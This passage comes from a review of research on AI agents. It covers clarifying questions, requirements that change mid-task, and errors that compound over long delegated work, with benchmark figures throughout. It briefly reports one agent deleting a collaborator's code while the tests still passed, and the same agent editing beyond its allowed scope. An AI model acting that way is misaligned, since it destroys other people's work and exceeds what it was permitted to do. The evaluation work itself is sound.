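Newer models in the paper's full results improved unevenly. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and resolved 55% of the software blockers, up from 27%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 24%, a difference within the margin of error. The full results don't include scores with complete information, so they show that GPT-5.5 succeeds more often than GPT-5.4 when information is missing, but not whether it loses less performance when information is removed.

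The newest models in HiL-Bench's results are from the first half of 2026. AM-Bench included the later GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody answered the agents' questions, so it can't show whether that model asks useful questions and uses the replies well.

### Whether judgment is the bottleneck

Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by their judgment about when to ask, not their ability to do the work. A simple calculation supports this. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, which have four on average. If it resolved each blocker independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. It actually solved 39.3%. On software tasks, which have about 3.5 blockers each, it resolved 35% of blockers. The same calculation predicts that it would solve about 7% of these tasks, and it solved 9.4%. Missed blockers are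 therefore enough to explain nearly all of the fall, even if Opus had no trouble using the answers.

If judgment is the bottleneck, getting the same model to ask more should raise its success rate. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with commercial coding harnesses. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of tasks with its standard settings. The researchers then added a question tool and told the agent that it must ask and would fail if it didn't. Codex's average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and it solved 53% of tasks, so GPT-5.5 was capable of solving many more tasks than it did with the standard settings.

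The same instructions did little for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7. It asked only 0.9 more questions on average and solved 12% of tasks. It responded better when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from the existing code, but its best score was still only 15%, up from 3% with standard settings. An instruction that greatly changes one agent's behavior may therefore barely affect another's. Because Claude Code never asked many questions, these results don't show that Opus 4.7 would fail if it had the answers. Some harnesses also discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation, so part of what looks like a model's poor judgment may come from the harness.

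Even with the best instructions, every agent in *HiL-Dynamics* did substantially worse than when it had all the information at the start. Part of this remaining gap could be due to ability, because an agent that resolves a blocker halfway through a task, instead of having the answer from the start, may have to undo work.

The evidence for the judgment claim is fairly good, but the size of the fall is a poor guide to everyday work. Trinh and colleagues admitted a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without help, and at least one model came close to 90% with every answer supplied. Given that selection, an agent that never asked would be expected to fall from around 90% to 5% or less. Agents also get no credit for resolving three blockers out of four. With one blocker per task, an agent that resolves 61% of blockers could solve up to 61% of tasks in a single attempt.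 Yang and colleagues found that many omissions in ordinary requests are harmless.

The simulated helper, ask_human, makes the test harder than real work in some ways and easier in others. A manager who was asked "Is there anything I should know about duplicates?" would probably mention the father and son, but ask_human would reject the question as irrelevant. When Trinh and colleagues checked the tool against human judgments, they found that it also rejected about 9% of the questions it should have answered. The test is easier than real work in that ask_human is always available and the instructions tell the agent to use it when stuck.

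### Detecting a gap, asking about it and using the answer

Every task in HiL-Bench has something missing, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would ask needless questions when the instructions were complete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of software faults. GPT-4o wrote a shorter, vaguer version of each report and played a user who had the full one. The paper separately tested whether agents noticed that information was missing, what they asked and how they used the answers. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

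To test detection, the researchers gave each agent either the full report or the vague one and let it decide whether to ask questions. They varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions, from a neutral statement that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a warning that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Vague reports without a question (neutral) | Full reports with a needless question (neutral) | Vague reports without a question (strong) | Full reports with a needless question (strong) |
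|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With strong encouragement, Sonnet 4 distinguished vague reports from full ones 89% of the time. Llama asked about nearly all the reports of both kinds, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it performed about as well as Sonnet 4 on standard coding tasks. Strong coding skills evidently don't guarantee that a model will notice missing information or ask about it.

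In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, so they did not have to decide when to ask. The agents solved up to 74% more tasks than with the same vague reports and no questions, equivalent to going from 23% of tasks solved to 40%. With questions, Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks as it did with full reports, while Llama solved only 54% as many.

Part of Llama's problem was that it asked fewer questions than the other models and phrased them vaguely. For example, it asked whether there were "any existing workarounds". DeepSeek often asked for technical details that a user was unlikely to know. The Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, which is roughly the right approach under Wang and colleagues' model.

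Agents can also fail to use the answers they get. The simulated user knew which files needed changing and would say so if asked. Qwen 3 Coder was sometimes told where a file was and then searched the code for it anyway. It solved 52% of the tasks in which it had been given locations and 55% of the others, while Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with locations and 38% without. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, because each model chose when to ask for locations, but Qwen's redundant searches show that it wasn't making full use of what it had been told.

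### Training agents to ask

If agents ask badly because their training never rewarded good questions, different rewards should help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the ones on their leaderboard, on 120 tasks in each domain. The model received 0.3 points for a question that found a blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also received a score from 0 to 1 equal to the share of blockers it had found.

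These rewards imply a threshold for asking. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new blocker earns 0.3 immediately and usually another 0.25 at the end, and one that doesn't loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if its chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1/(0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. The researchers could change this threshold by changing the penalty, for example to suit a user who is harder to reach.

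After training, the model's precision, recall and pass rate all improved on new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than which facts are usually missing from database questions. But there were only 30 test tasks per domain, so a single task changes the pass rate by over three points. All the training tasks contained blockers, so the model had no practice at recognising complete instructions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to weigh the value of a question, reports results on both complete and vague instructions. Its agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

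Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate model, CLARITI, to ask questions before a coding agent starts work. They first measured which missing details were most closely associated with failure. Error messages came top, so they gave questions about errors the largest reward. They also rewarded questions that the user could answer, and penalised those that repeated the report or would fit almost any fault. CLARITI has 8 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. They compared it with GPT-5 on 250 incomplete reports, using the same coding agent throughout:

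| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 succeeded at effectively the same rate, differing by only three tasks. CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, and 26% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

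For both models, though, only about 37% of the questions asked for something that was in the full report and missing from the incomplete one. The assumption that the user knows the answer therefore failed for many of their questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions and trained the model again, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. They attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. An earlier stage of training had a higher share, 38%, but its success rate was just 24.2%. Success probably depends on what CLARITI asks about as well as on whether the user can answer.

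The rule for asking shows roughly how much a user gains from fewer questions. If each question takes the user five minutes, CLARITI's questions take 15 minutes per task and raise the chance of success by 14.4 percentage points. They are worth asking if a solved task saves the user more than about 104 minutes (15/0.144). GPT-5's questions take 25.5 minutes and add 13.2 points, so a solved task would have to save more than about 193 minutes.

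## Requirements that change while the agent is working

An agent that asks all the right questions can still follow instructions that no longer apply. Suppose the agent tidying the customer records has merged 300 pairs of duplicates and corrected 200 addresses when the requirements change. Its next step should depend on what changed.

The manager might mention a rule she hadn't thought to state, such as that a father and son at the same address count as two customers. This is a late disclosure, and because the rule held from the start, any merge that broke it was already a mistake. Or she might correct herself. For example, she might have told the agent to keep the number in the "new phone" column and then discovered that the column holds fax numbers. She still wants the same thing, but the agent has to redo every choice that relied on her statement.

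A change of goal, such as the sales department's decision to have a separate entry for every branch office, makes some correct work wrong.

The agent's environment can also change without new instructions. For example, a colleague might correct 40 addresses in the live table while the agent works from a copy it exported that morning. The agent's copy is then out of date, and writing it back would erase the corrections.

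| Event | Was the earlier work right? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late disclosure | Some of it never was | Find the merges that break the rule and split them |
| Correction | Not where it relied on the false statement | Replace the fax numbers |
| Change of goal | Yes, but some of it is now wrong | Split the merged branches, keep the corrected addresses |
| Stale observations | Yes, when the agent last looked | Read the live table again before writing to it |

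In each case the agent should stop before it does more of the wrong work, keep what is still valid, undo what isn't, and check the result against the current situation. Starting again is a poor substitute because it would discard 200 good addresses and wouldn't retrieve any letters the agent had already sent to customers.

Ordinary tests often don't check whether the agent kept valid work. An agent that erased the colleague's 40 addresses and then merged every duplicate correctly would pass a test that checked only for duplicates. A preservation check catches this error by testing whether work that was still valid is intact.

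### Noticing that the goal has changed

Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, studied changing goals in 315 customer-service tasks from banking, airlines and retail. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, for example unlocking a bank card and then disputing a charge. The researchers counted the agent as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the customer to a human. On newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%. (Their headline figure of 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is best ignored, because their appendix explains that they ran out of credits before they could measure it.)

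Agents can acknowledge a goal more easily than they can achieve it. Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but scored higher on the airline tasks (69.9% against 59.5%, with partial credit). Most of the changes only add another task. For example, if a customer has a card unlocked and then disputes a charge, the card should stay unlocked, so the agent has nothing to undo. Without results for the same tasks with a fixed goal, it is impossible to tell how much of the failure the changes caused.

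*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how many tasks agents completed. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, such as an online shop and a map. The user interrupts to add a requirement, fix a mistake in the request or drop a condition. The researchers first ran each agent on the initial request, then replayed the run and delivered the new message 60% of the way through. After an added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%, and the other four models completed between 23% and 38%.

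In the comparison runs, the agent never received the message, but the researchers still scored it against the final goal. Opus completed 22 tasks without the message and 91 with it, so it used the new information. Without the message, most models scored near zero on corrections, because they were pursuing a mistaken request. They scored much higher on tasks where the user dropped a condition, presumably because a result that meets a strict request often meets a looser one too.

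These comparisons give a lower limit on performance. They don't show how much performance Opus lost by learning the requirement late, because nobody gave it the complete request at the start.

### The same requirements, given early or late

To measure that loss, researchers have to keep the final requirements the same and vary only when the model receives them. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this for language models in ordinary conversation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. They tested 15 models, the newest from early 2025, and ran ten conversations for every instruction in each condition.

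Scores fell by 39% on average when the models received the pieces over several messages. The models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. Stronger models lost about as large a share of their scores as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro retained 64.5% of its score, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B retained 62.5%.

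The models mostly became less consistent. Their scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the difference between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a complete answer before they had the necessary facts and then relied on it too heavily. An agent that does this might first assume that two people at one address are the same customer, and later adjust that assumption instead of reconsidering it.

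Repeating the facts only partly helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1% when it received the instruction in pieces over several messages. The score rose to 65.3% when the user restated all earlier pieces in every message, and to 76.6% when the user restated everything at the end. The earlier conversation therefore still lowered the score even when the latest message contained every fact.

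Newer models have the same difficulty. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking still does much worse when the instruction arrives in pieces. Training seems to help, though. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026), Luo, Liu and colleagues trained models to keep a short running memory instead of relying on the whole conversation, and those models did better even when given the full history at test time. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes from tests on five models that training can largely close the gap when the only guide to correct answers is the model's own answers to complete instructions.

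*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 181 tasks using real websites, with the user revising the request while the agent worked. Some revisions add a requirement, as when a user who asked for a daytime flight later says it must be nonstop. Others replace one, as when the user asks for an overnight flight instead. Some replacements apply only under a condition that the agent must check. For example, the user may want the overnight flight only if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

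Each revision arrived when a language model judged that the agent had reached a particular stage, such as finishing its first search. This makes the timing of revisions more comparable across agents than Zou and colleagues' fixed 60% point. In a sample of tasks, agents reached the stage for the first revision 57% of the way through the run on average, but in nearly half of those tasks their timing differed by more than 40 percentage points.

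Full success ranged from 28.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 43.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 36.5%. An agent that never reached a stage did not receive the next revision and therefore failed that revision's requirements. These scores thus also reflect ordinary difficulties with the websites.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same five models 30 tasks in which the revisions only added requirements, and compared the results with those from giving the models all the requirements at once. Late delivery improved the result in 32% of model-task pairs, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-Flash did better with late delivery on tasks from both sources, while Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on both. The sample is small, but it is good evidence that late information doesn't always make results worse. An agent searching for flights, for example, can often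 meet a new requirement by narrowing its list of results, without undoing any work.

Their results also cast doubt on acknowledgement as a measure of recovery. Each of the five models immediately adjusted to a revision in an appropriate way 67% to 69% of the time. DeepSeek satisfied 68% of the revised requirements when it did this and 64% when it didn't.

### Changes that the agent has to see for itself

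*EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared announced changes with changes in the surroundings. Its agents shop or find videos on simulated websites for a person wearing a camera. Across 200 tasks, six models completed 86.1% when text stated the final requirements, 64.2% when they received the whole video and all the requests beforehand, and 63.4% when the video and requests arrived during the work. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from interpreting the video. Receiving the video and requests during the work lowered completion by less than one percentage point on average.

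This average combines two kinds of change that had different results. When the user asked to replace one choice with another, average success was 75% with updates during the work and 68% with everything provided beforehand. When a later scene showed that an earlier choice was wrong and nobody pointed it out, average success was 50% with updates during the work and 61% with everything provided beforehand. These averages cover only 14 tasks of the first type and 15 of the second, so the exact figures aren't reliable. The difference is still plausible, because without a request the agent has to notice for itself that something has changed.

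Finished work was harder to revise than work in progress. On 98 tasks, Chen and colleagues compared requests that changed while the agent was working with requests that changed after it had stopped. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 73.5% of the tasks when the change came during the work and 53.1% when it came afterward. In most of the tasks it failed only when the change came afterward, it had found a valid new item but left the old one selected as well.

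Most updates in this benchmark came too early to require the agent to undo earlier work. Only 14.6% arrived when the website already satisfied the original request and had to be changed to satisfy the new one. A small average loss is less reassuring if the agent usually had little to undo.

### Two continuations from one saved state

In SWE-Shift, Huang and colleagues' test of coding agents, an agent begins an ordinary repair to a software project. At a chosen point, the researchers save its history, files, available tools and the rest of its working state. They then resume from that point twice, once with a change that matters to the task and once without. These matched continuations control for the work already done.

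The benchmark has 120 scenarios built on 17 real code repositories, with ten scenarios for each of 12 kinds of change. Huang and colleagues introduced each change at nine successive points, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations per system. They included a scenario only if an agent that ignored the change would fail, a correct solution was still possible with the agent's own tools, and at least two different correct solutions passed the tests.

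A continuation succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to it, including the preservation checks. These matter because an agent can pass the original tests even after deleting a collaborator's work. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol was repairing Django, a framework for building websites, when a collaborator added a way to control how certain database operations combine. The agent used the addition at first but deleted it while finishing the repair, and all 39 original tests passed.

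All 17 systems did worse after the requirements changed. The table shows nine of them and uses the stricter measure of retention, which counts only pairs where both continuations succeeded.

| System | Clean success | Shifted success | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 42.6 points | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 43.7 points | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 37.7 points | 26.5% |
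| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 33.7 points | 23.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 19.3 points | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 23.65% | 8.63% | 15.0 points | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 12.5 points | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.17% | 5.43% | 7.7 points | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 10.1 points | 6.0% |

Systems that succeed more often when requirements stay fixed (clean success) also succeed more often when requirements change (shifted success). Across all 17 systems, the correlation between the two is 0.97, and an extra 10 points of clean success goes with about 3 more points of shifted success. Retention, the share of its successes that a system keeps after a change, is only weakly correlated with clean success. That correlation is 0.28, and it vanishes without the two systems with the lowest clean success. GPT-6 Astra succeeds three times as often as Kimi-K2.6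 in both conditions, but its retention is slightly lower.

Small differences in retention don't mean much here. Huang and colleagues report their main results without margins of error, and the 120 scenarios share only 23 starting versions of the code, so the 1,080 pairs are far from independent.

### Which changes do the damage, and when

The averages combine kinds of change that differ greatly in difficulty. Huang and colleagues report paired success for each kind. A pair counts as a success if both continuations succeed or if the agent had correctly finished before the change was due.

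- When a user added valid code to the part that the agent was editing, Kimi-K3 reached 63.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.8%.
- When a change elsewhere in the project affected the agent's code indirectly, GPT-6 Astra reached 57.3%.
- When a hidden requirement came to light, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero. Fable 5.1 led with 16.2%, and Astra had 14.9%.
- When a running process or a shared resource changed, 16 systems scored zero and the other scored 0.6%.
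- When a tool or login session changed so that earlier calls stopped working, every system scored zero.
- When the agent's evidence described an earlier state of the project, every system scored zero.

The zeros in the last two results may reflect failures on the underlying tasks rather than a complete inability to handle the changes, because paired success also requires the agent to succeed when the same task continues without the change. Of the 24 cases that Huang and colleagues describe individually, four involve these two kinds of change, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four even without the change. Success rates without the change, broken down by kind, would show how far this explains the zeros.

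The leading systems did worse when requirements changed late in the work than when they changed early. From the first three intervention points to the last three, average paired success fell by 20.1 percentage points for Astra, 15.4 for Fable 5.1, 12.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.9 for Opus 5. Astra averages 20.3% over all nine intervention points, so its fall would mean roughly 30% for early changes and 10% for late ones. Kimi-K2.6 improved by 2.2 percentage points and GLM-5.3-Flash by 3.0.

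Kimi-K2.6 averages only 7.1%, so its score had much less room to fall than Astra's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that weaker agents cope better with late changes. A late change also leaves an agent with a longer history and more finished work to reconsider, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Intervention points are set by the number of actions taken, so two agents may have made different amounts of progress by the same point.

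### Fresh information, less history or more computing

Huang and colleagues tried three aids on five systems, none of them among the four leaders. They first told the agent that something had changed, then also gave it a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these aids raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, to between 10.9% and 17.5%. Removing the old conversation added the most for four of the five systems, and it added 5.5 points for MiniMax-M2.7. This fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that models rely too much on earlier answers.

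Giving the systems more computing helped less. The standard budget allowed each continuation a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Each doubling up to four million added between 0.8 and 2.7 points, but the increase from four million to 16 million added at most 0.3, so running out of tokens evidently wasn't the main problem for these systems.

Zhang and colleagues' web experiment suggests that an agent that discards its history needs a good replacement for it. They tested several ways of handling a revision, all with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Continuing normally satisfied 64.7% of the requirements on average, and clearing the history made almost no difference (64.8%). Rewriting the accumulated requests as one up-to-date instruction, while keeping the history and the browser's state, raised the average to 71.8% and saved about five steps per task. Returning the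 browser to its starting point lowered the average to 58.6%, because the agent had to repeat work that was still useful.

In the customer-records example, the manager should therefore restate the whole job, including the new branch rule, and the agent should continue from the current table. This advice is only a reasonable guess for other agents, because Zhang and colleagues tested one model and the leading systems in SWE-Shift may not need the same help.

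### How much of the loss the change explains

The disturbed continuations in SWE-Shift face two checks that the undisturbed ones don't. The agent must look at the current state after the change and before its next edit. It must also carry out any necessary recovery steps in order and look again after its last edit. In a repair to the scikit-learn library, GPT-5.6 Sol regained access to up-to-date evidence but edited the code without consulting it again. The original task checks passed and the continuation failed. (It had also edited more than it was allowed to.)

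Such checks are defensible, because the manager wouldn't want an agent to make a habit of overwriting live tables without reading them, even if it sometimes did no damage. But the checks also mean that the 42.6-point gap for Astra reflects both wrong results and right results reached unsafely. Huang and colleagues recorded the agents' actions, so they could rescore the same runs without the extra checks and report both figures.

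The gap is also weak evidence about changing requirements in particular, because only three of the 12 kinds of change concern what the agent has to achieve: a late disclosure, a correction and a revised goal. The other nine concern code, tools, outside effects and evidence, and the average weights all 12 equally. A manager who often changes her mind but has a stable database faces a very different mix of changes. Zhang and colleagues found that late requirements did about as much good as harm, and that result may be a better guide for her, as long as the new requirements leave finished work intact.

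Chance can also lower retention. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control the models' randomness, so two undisturbed continuations from the same saved state could end differently. Suppose an agent has a 67% chance of success from every saved state. If one undisturbed continuation succeeds, a second will also succeed only 67% of the time. Measured retention would be 67% even though nothing had changed, and a reader might wrongly attribute the failures to a change.

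In general, let $p_i$ be the chance of success from saved state $i$ without a disturbance. If the two continuations are independent, expected retention between them is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p_i^2}{\text{average of } p_i}.$$

This is always between the average success rate and 100%. It equals the average if every state is equally hard, and it reaches 100% if the agent always succeeds from some states and always fails from the others. Astra's measured retention of 30.2% should therefore be compared with a value between 67% and 100%, and it is between 30% and 45% of that value.

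Randomness can't explain the fall in Astra's success from 67.35% to 24.79%, because two sets of undisturbed continuations would have about the same average. It mainly affects comparisons between systems. The standard for Kimi-K2.6 could be anywhere from 20.5% to 100%, so its retention of 34.6% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 30.2%. Huang and colleagues also ran the systems under different settings, with the open-weight models in their least random mode and the four leaders in the companies' own applications. Even the least random mode leaves some variation, as Laban and Hayashi found with GPT-4o.

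A second undisturbed continuation would show how many of the lost successes the change caused. The researchers would run two undisturbed continuations and one disturbed one from each saved state, which increases the number of continuations by half. Suppose that 80% of Astra's undisturbed successes recurred in the second undisturbed run. Out of every 100 successes, 20 would then be lost without any change and about 70 with it, so the change would account for about 50.

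Even this wouldn't show whether agents do worse because of what changed or just because they were interrupted. Two related benchmarks that Huang and colleagues describe have controls for this. In SWE-Touch, the user sometimes makes an edit that conflicts with the agent's task and sometimes one that helps with the task but doesn't solve it. If the helpful edits also cause failures, the conflict can't be the whole explanation. In SpecPath, the agent reads the full history of a changing specification before it writes any code, while the final requirements stay the same. An agent that fails has trouble working out which requirements still apply, since it has no half-finished work to repair.

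## Errors that build up over long delegated work

Delegated work can go wrong even if the requirements never change. Suppose that on Monday the agent tidying the customer records wrongly merges those of a father and son. On Tuesday the manager asks it to total each customer's spending, and on Wednesday to give a discount to everyone who has spent over £1,000. The agent follows both instructions correctly, but the father spent £600 and the son £500, so their merged record gets a discount that neither of them earned.

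After a single change of plan, somebody can check the result against the new requirements. In a series of small instructions, each result becomes the input to the next, and an error stays in the table until somebody notices it. If nobody notices the bad merge, the manager's records are still wrong on Friday, even if the agent did well in between. The chance of five successes in a row (pass^5) doesn't measure how errors carry over, because each attempt in a test starts from a fresh copy of the data.

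### Documents after twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures such damage using pairs of edits that cancel out. This avoids the usual need for a correct version of the document after every edit. In the paper's benchmark, DELEGATE-52, a model might have to split a charity's accounts into one file for each expense category and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back into a single list in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so any difference is damage.

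Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output. The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, including crystallography, subtitles and music notation. A separate program for each domain scores how much of the content survives. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. A model loses no points for writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, but it loses points if it changes the amount to 800 g.

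Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, six of which appear here:

| Model | Content kept after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
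| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The top three models lost 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. A short test would have missed much of the difference between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20. The newer GPT-5.4 led GPT-5 by 3 points at first and by 23 at the end.

About 80% of all the losses came from critical failures, which the table defines as a drop of at least 10 points in the score over a single round trip. Stronger models had fewer critical failures, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors. Because the losses are concentrated in these failures, an average loss of 25% doesn't mean that every document ends up a quarter wrong. Gemini, for example, had no critical failure in 62% of its runs.

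The type of damage also differed, with weaker models mostly deleting content and the leading ones mostly leaving it in place but corrupting it. A manager would probably notice 50 missing customers sooner than 50 wrong phone numbers.

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Gemini kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains. Edits that reorganised a whole document by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, such as merging duplicate customers, led models to do more damage than edits that changed details in one place.

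The models damaged longer documents more, and the effect grew with the number of interactions. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. It preserved 91.4% of a 1,000-token document but 59.9% of a 10,000-token one. The models normally also received related documents that they didn't need, such as the charity's expenses policy, and the effect of these grew in a similar way. Without them, GPT-5.4's score was 0.4 points higher after two interactions and 6.3 points higher after 20.

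Four GPT models did worse with tools than without them, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT-5.4, even though tools let a model change one line of a file without rewriting the rest. Laban and colleagues used a basic harness, and the models still often rewrote whole files instead of editing them with code. A better harness might give a different result.

In a longer experiment, the losses slowed over time. GPT-5.4 kept 72.9% after 20 interactions and 58.7% after 100, so it lost about twice as much in the first 20 as in the next 80. This could happen even if the model never became more careful. Suppose the model never damages half the documents because they are easy, and the other half lose 10% of their remaining content on every round trip. The average loss would fall from 5 points on the first round trip to about 2 on the tenth, because the damaged documents would have less content left.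 The model also had only five to ten different edits for each set of documents, so it was repeating edits that might already have done their damage.

Ordinary office work doesn't involve splitting and merging the same accounts ten times, so the 25% isn't a forecast for it. The method can also miss an error that a model makes in the first edit and happens to reverse in the second, even though that error would have misled a person who used the intermediate version. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and conditions, and it gives good evidence that a test with one or two edits understates the damage over 20.

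### Code that agents have to extend

Code that works correctly can still make later changes harder. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write 36 programs and then extend them, in 196 stages altogether. The first version of one program, a code search tool, handles only Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it.

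At each stage, or checkpoint, the agent starts a new conversation and receives the latest specification and its own earlier code. It passes a checkpoint only if its program passes every test, including the tests from earlier checkpoints, which serve as preservation checks. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. No agent passed every checkpoint of any program.

The score is this low partly because the tests are strict. The agents never see them and have to work out how the program should handle unusual cases. At 66.8% of checkpoints, GPT-5.5 passed the tests for behavior that the specification explicitly described.

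Errors carried forward explain some of the rest. GPT-5.5's score rises from 14.8% to 28.1% without the tests from earlier checkpoints. It got the new work fully right at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of those the program failed an older test, either because an earlier bug was still there or because the new work had broken something.

The agents also did worse as the programs grew. Across all models, the pass rate for explicitly described behavior fell from 64.6% to 35.5% between the first and last checkpoints, while the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. But the later checkpoints may also be harder. Orlanski and colleagues never replaced an agent's code with a clean version, because they wanted the agent to face the consequences of its own decisions. A second run that started each checkpoint from clean code would show how much those decisions contributed to the decline.

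They also measured the structure of the code directly. Each function's weight is the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 20 × 10 = 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines, which weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each. Its erosion is 200 out of 400, or 50%.

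Erosion increased in 77% of runs. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical code for each new option. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a known wasteful pattern, increased in 75.5% of runs.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects written mainly by people:

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
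|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion increased | 77% | 53% |

They also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. That comparison is weaker, because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while a human project's step is the interval between two sampled commits (saved changes), which could contain a small fix or months of work. The averages compare new agent programs with maintained human ones, but the difference is large, and only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

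Poor structure may not have caused the failed tests. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid specific bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but its pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code may help when a program goes through more changes than the benchmark's three to eight checkpoints, but the benchmark doesn't show this.

### The half-life model

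Errors can also build up within a single long task. The main data on this come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a range of tasks and ran agents on the same ones. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes experts two hours in much less time.

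Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Success then falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays. For a task of length *t* and an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*,

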